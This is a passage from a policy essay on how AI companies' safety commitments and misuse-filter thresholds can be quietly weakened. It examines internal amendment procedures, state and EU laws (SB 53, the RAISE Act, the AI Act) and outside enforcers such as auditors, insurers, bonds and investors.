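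Much of this growth may be desirable, since more defenders can repair more software, and OpenAI said at the start that it expected the programme to change. But the risk grows with the number of members, even if the checks remain equally good. If each verified account has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being controlled by someone who would misuse it, the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 1% with 100 accounts and 63% with 10,000.

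The Next Web says that OpenAI's framework governs how capable a model is, not who may use it. If that is right, admitting another thousand members need not trigger the sort of review that a more capable model would. A company could close this gap by capping the number of verified accounts and allowing only the board to raise the cap. It could also require members to requalify every year, and it could publish the number of misuse cases it finds per thousand accounts.

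### Leaders can repeal what they adopted

All these designs bind staff more tightly than they bind the executives who adopted them. Executives can weaken most of them without formally repealing anything.

| Design | A quiet way around it |
|---|---|
| Separate handling of complaints | Executives hear important customers themselves |
| Delay and second approval | They appoint an agreeable second approver |
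| Miss-rate test | They narrow the definition of a harmful request |
| Floor | They choose an easier measure of robustness |
| Expiry dates | They renew every relaxation automatically |
| Original baseline | They set a new baseline with each model |
| Veto | They replace the person who holds it |
| Verified access | They admit more people |

Companies can also change their written policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies and found that all of them provide for updates. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI formally reviews its framework at least once a year, and leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes.

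At Anthropic, the board has to consult the Trust before approving an amendment, but the Trust doesn't have to agree. The company must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. Although the board must approve each amendment, Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. One gave the Trust its power to demand external reviews. Another narrowed the group entitled to see completely unredacted Risk Reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

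An earlier amendment shows how a company can relax a rule after breaking it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of safety evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Its new policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The extension may well have been the right decision, but employees who see a deadline doubled after a three-day delay have less reason to worry about missing the next one.

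In its policy, Anthropic now promises to "strive to avoid" making any of its public safety goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them. The policy contains no similar promise about the floor for its classifiers.

A company could make its promises harder to repeal by letting amendments that strengthen them take effect at once but requiring 90 days' public notice for amendments that weaken them. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after that. At that pace, executives couldn't drop a promise just to release a model that was nearly ready. They would have to decide before the previous model came out, when they knew less about what they would give up by keeping the promise. The notice period would also have to apply to its own repeal, or the board could abolish it and then drop the promise without notice.

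A notice period works only if somebody objects when the board ignores it. Anthropic's employees can report a breach, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures, but neither can reverse a board decision. If any weakening of the policy required the consent of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, instead of only a consultation, people who don't run the business could block the change.

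## Commitments enforced from outside the company

Unlike the Long-Term Benefit Trust, regulators, customers, insurers and investors are outside Anthropic's structure, so executives can't reduce these groups' powers by amending a policy. But outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they can find out when the company breaks it and penalize the breach.

The model of safeguards shows how these two requirements combine. With a = 2 and b = 4, a company that outsiders trust gains 4 by breaking a promise of perfect strictness. If the company doesn't care about its reputation, a fine of 4 is just enough to stop it, provided that outsiders notice every breach. If they notice only one breach in four, the expected fine falls to 1, and the strictest promise the company will keep allows a laxity of 1, half of what it would choose under discretion. Restoring perfect strictness would then take a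 fine of 16. Enforcing secret thresholds therefore requires either very large penalties or better ways for outsiders to see what the company is doing.

### What three laws require after a revision

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these companies to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year. After a "material modification", they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law doesn't forbid companies from weakening a promise or require them to warn anyone beforehand. Zhu notes that it also doesn't define "material modification".

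A company that does not follow its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that are made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

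New York's RAISE Act will impose much the same duties from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the amended version closely tracks California's law. The amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), contains the same 30-day duty and bans on false statements. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act gives private citizens no right to sue. Unlike California, New York gives a new office in its financial regulator a general power to require further reports, including copies of frameworks.

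The European Union's AI Act sets legal duties, and companies can use a voluntary code to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the code's chapter on safety and security. Companies that sign must create a safety framework, implement it and keep it up to date, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Zhu writes that they must reassess the framework at least every twelve months, add a changelog stating how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* adds that they must also reassess it when they have reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined it or will do so.

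Penalties in the EU are much larger. According to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, 3% is €300 million. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

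Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way to federal law. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft that would do this. Its sponsors then revised it as the FRONTIER Act, and one policy director quoted by Capitol Releases welcomed its narrower override and strong auditing provisions. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom was still criticising the federal government for failing to create any meaningful oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). His plans for stricter state standards are so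 far only recommendations.

### Whether the laws reach a filter's threshold

These duties mainly concern the published framework. They reach an operating setting only indirectly, and how far depends on what the company has written.

Suppose a company covered by SB 53 changes the threshold on its biological weapons filter, so that the filter misses 10% of harmful requests instead of 1%.

| What the company has published | Likely position under SB 53 |
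|---|---|
| A promise to miss no more than 2% | It has broken its framework, and the attorney general can sue |
| A promise of "appropriate" safeguards | It can argue that it has kept its promise, and it has no change of text to report |
| A new statement that protection is as strong as ever | The statement is misleading, unless the company reasonably believed it |
| Nothing about the filter | It has probably broken no duty |

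SB 53 also requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A threshold change would probably not trigger this requirement, because the filter is separate from the model and each company describes in its own framework how it decides what counts as substantial. The law also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A looser filter for questions about illegal drugs would almost always fall outside it.

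Employees are most likely to notice an unannounced change. According to AGORA's text, a developer may not punish staff who manage these risks for reporting a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general or a federal authority. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to whoever made a report, and share the reports with directors every quarter. If a developer moves a threshold without breaking a promise, an employee who reports it would need to show reasonable grounds for believing that the danger was substantial.

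The other two regimes have more scope to cover filters. New York's new office could require companies to report changes to important safeguards without new legislation. According to Kennedys, a company in the EU must be able to demonstrate why its model's risks are acceptable, including which protections are in place. Loosening those protections far enough might undermine that case, and the AI Office can ask companies for unpublished information.

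### A duty to list each change

A company may explain why it revised its framework without disclosing everything it changed. Anthropic explained at length why version 3.0 of its policy loosened commitments that applied to the company alone. But according to Zhu, Anthropic never mentioned that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu proposes that companies list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker, in a form that readers can check against the text. A redline (a marked-up copy of the text) would satisfy this duty, though Zhu acknowledges that it marks trivial and important edits alike. The redline Zhu traced did not show whether two of its five material changes strengthened or weakened the commitment. A list that states the direction of each change is therefore more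 useful than a redline alone.

Readers also need the old versions to check a company's account of what it changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework lists the changes across four versions, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier texts from the portal. An auditor with only the latest text would treat every earlier weakening as part of the normal standard. The AI Office already receives each update from the companies that signed the EU Code, so it could compare the versions without a new law.

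SB 53's existing duty to publish a justification for material modifications within 30 days may not be working. Zhu counted 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and found no explanation of them. xAI was bound by the duty if SB 53 covers the company and the changes amount to a material modification under the law.

Zhu also compared revisions from before and after California's duty began. If vague mentions count as omissions, companies' accounts omitted 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions (92 of 153) and 67% in the five later ones (160 of 239). The omission rate did not fall, but this is weak evidence that the law failed. If each revision counts equally, the averages are 63% and 68%, and 16 of the 56 possible ways to split the eight revisions into groups of three and five give a gap at least that large in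 the same direction.

The two groups also have only two companies in common, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's rate rose, while Google DeepMind's fell. The later group includes Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not cover. Because California requires a justification rather than a list of changes, a company could comply fully without identifying most of them.

A law could require companies to run the old and new filters on the same test and report how often each one misses harmful content and how often it blocks harmless content. This would reveal a changed threshold, which a list of changed commitments would not. Publishing exact miss rates might help attackers choose a target, so it may be safer for a regulator to receive the figures in confidence and publish only whether the filter became looser.

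### Customers, evaluators, insurers and investors

Several other parties could enforce a promise, though most of the tools in the table exist only in other forms or for other purposes.

| Enforcer | What already exists | What is still an idea or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Enforceable contracts | A standard refund if a filter exceeds an agreed miss rate |
| Outside evaluators | Voluntary tests, and Californian laws on auditors | Compulsory checks throughout a model's life |
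| Insurers | Liability cover for technology companies | Premiums that depend on a misuse filter's miss rate |
| Holder of a bond | Forfeitable deposits in industries such as mining | A deposit that an AI company loses if it loosens a filter |
| Investors | Laws against misleading shareholders | A duty to report each important safeguard change |

A contract can constrain a filter's threshold directly. The school software firm from the earlier example could insist on running an agreed set of test requests every month and getting a refund if the filter misses too many. But it would bargain only for what it needs, and it might give up the clause in return for a discount. Someone who could be harmed by a loosened weapons filter has no contract with the AI company and no say in that decision. Customers who want fewer refusals can also use contracts to make tightening expensive.

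Outside evaluators can examine what customers can't, if a company gives them access. California passed two laws on such evaluations in September 2026. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the state must set up a register of auditors by 1 January 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out audits the law covers. These audits examine the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could check whether a filter still meets a promise in the company's framework.

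The laws don't appear to require AI developers to undergo such audits. The Governor of California's November recommendations would require independent testing during training, development and deployment. The Gujarat audits suggest that it would also matter who pays the auditors.

An insurer has its own money at stake and could charge more when a filter weakens. But it may care little about the worst disasters, because policies limit what it has to pay. An insurer that covers losses of up to $500 million bears only 1% of a $50 billion disaster. Insurers would also struggle to price an event that has never happened. Insurance therefore suits frequent, measurable harms such as fraud better than biological attacks.

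A company that posts a forfeitable bond hands over money in advance and loses it if a test shows it has broken its promise. If loosening a filter would earn $20 million and a tester would catch it half the time, the bond has to exceed $40 million to deter the company. The test also has to be large. Suppose a filter really misses 1% of harmful requests and the company forfeits the bond if the filter misses more than 2% in a monthly test. With 300 requests per test, the company would lose its bond through bad luck alone in about one year in three. With 3,000, this would almost never happen.

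Investor-disclosure law covers some statements about safeguards. US law forbids companies to mislead investors about important facts, and both regulators and shareholders can sue. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic became a listed company in November 2026, which gives far more people a financial reason to check its statements. But disclosure law protects people who buy shares, and they have little reason to complain if a looser filter raises profits and nobody discovers any misuse. A company can also reduce its legal risk by telling investors from the start that it may change its safeguards at any time.

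### Promises that rivals make together

When rivals all want to loosen their filters to win customers, a company that binds only itself may lose business. Suppose that if only one company loosens its filters, it takes customers worth 3 from its rival but suffers 2 in damage. If both loosen, neither gains customers and each suffers the damage.

| Result for the first company | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
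|---|---|---|
| First company stays strict | 0 | −3 |
| First company loosens | 1 | −2 |

Whatever the rival does, the first company does better by 1 if it loosens its safeguards. The rival faces the same choice, so both loosen and end up with −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by staying strict. A penalty slightly above 1 on anyone who loosens would keep both strict, and neither would incur it. If the penalty applied to only one company, that company would stay strict while its rival loosened, and it would end up with −3.

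Agreements in which rivals promise not to offer what customers want are generally suspect under competition law. Customers can see an agreement to keep filters strict as an agreement to sell a worse product. Large companies might also use such an agreement to burden smaller competitors.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than filters, but even an unproven allegation gives companies' lawyers a reason to be cautious about joint promises. In the US Chamber of Commerce's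 *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Companies can probably cooperate more safely on measuring safeguards than on deciding how strict they should be. The common jailbreak rating that Anthropic is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others would let outsiders compare safeguards while each company chose its own settings. The temptation in the table would remain, but a company could check whether a rival had loosened its filter before using that as a reason to loosen its own. A legal minimum would go further, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement, and the law can also bind rivals who would have refused to sign one.

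### The costs of outside enforcement

Outside enforcement can lock in a bad filter. A law that froze Fable 5's launch filters would have done so, whereas one that set a maximum miss rate would have allowed any new filter that met it. But a legislature may choose a measure before anyone knows which one works. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, objected to California's auditing laws partly because national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua. Newsom had vetoed a broader AI bill in 2024, saying it would impose strict standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether companies were using the model in high-risk settings.

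Enforcement can also discourage companies from making precise promises. Under SB 53, a company that promises to miss at most 1% of dangerous requests and misses 2% risks a penalty, while one that promises only "appropriate" safeguards and misses 20% may not. The law requires every framework to address ten topics but doesn't set minimum standards for them. The baseline standards that California is considering could fix this by applying to companies regardless of what they promised.

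The ban on false statements could have a similar effect. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, readers debated whether the ban would make companies less willing to talk about catastrophic risk. One said it should do more good than harm as long as the law also forces companies to say something sufficiently detailed. Zhu's figures show no sign that companies began dropping promises faster after the law took effect. Weakenings made up 78% of material changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards. But these figures cover only a few companies and can't show which promises a company decided never to make.

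Finally, outside enforcers also have discretion. California's attorney general can choose whether to sue, and a court sets the penalty according to how severe it considers the violation. The Senate draft that Stan describes would let the federal government block unsafe models, and California's governor wants the power to order an emergency shutdown. Officials with these powers could be persuaded not to use them. Blocking a model before release disappoints some customers, but blocking it a year later could disrupt hospitals and businesses that depend on it. A company could therefore expect more leniency once its product was in wide use, much as a firm with a soft budget constraint expects a bailout.

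Governments with discretion can also be too strict, as may have happened with the export controls on Fable 5. A government could limit its discretion by publishing in advance what evidence would lead it to block a model and what fix would lead it to lift the block. Conditions that required confirmed harm would often take effect too late, as the capital triggers in US banking law often do.
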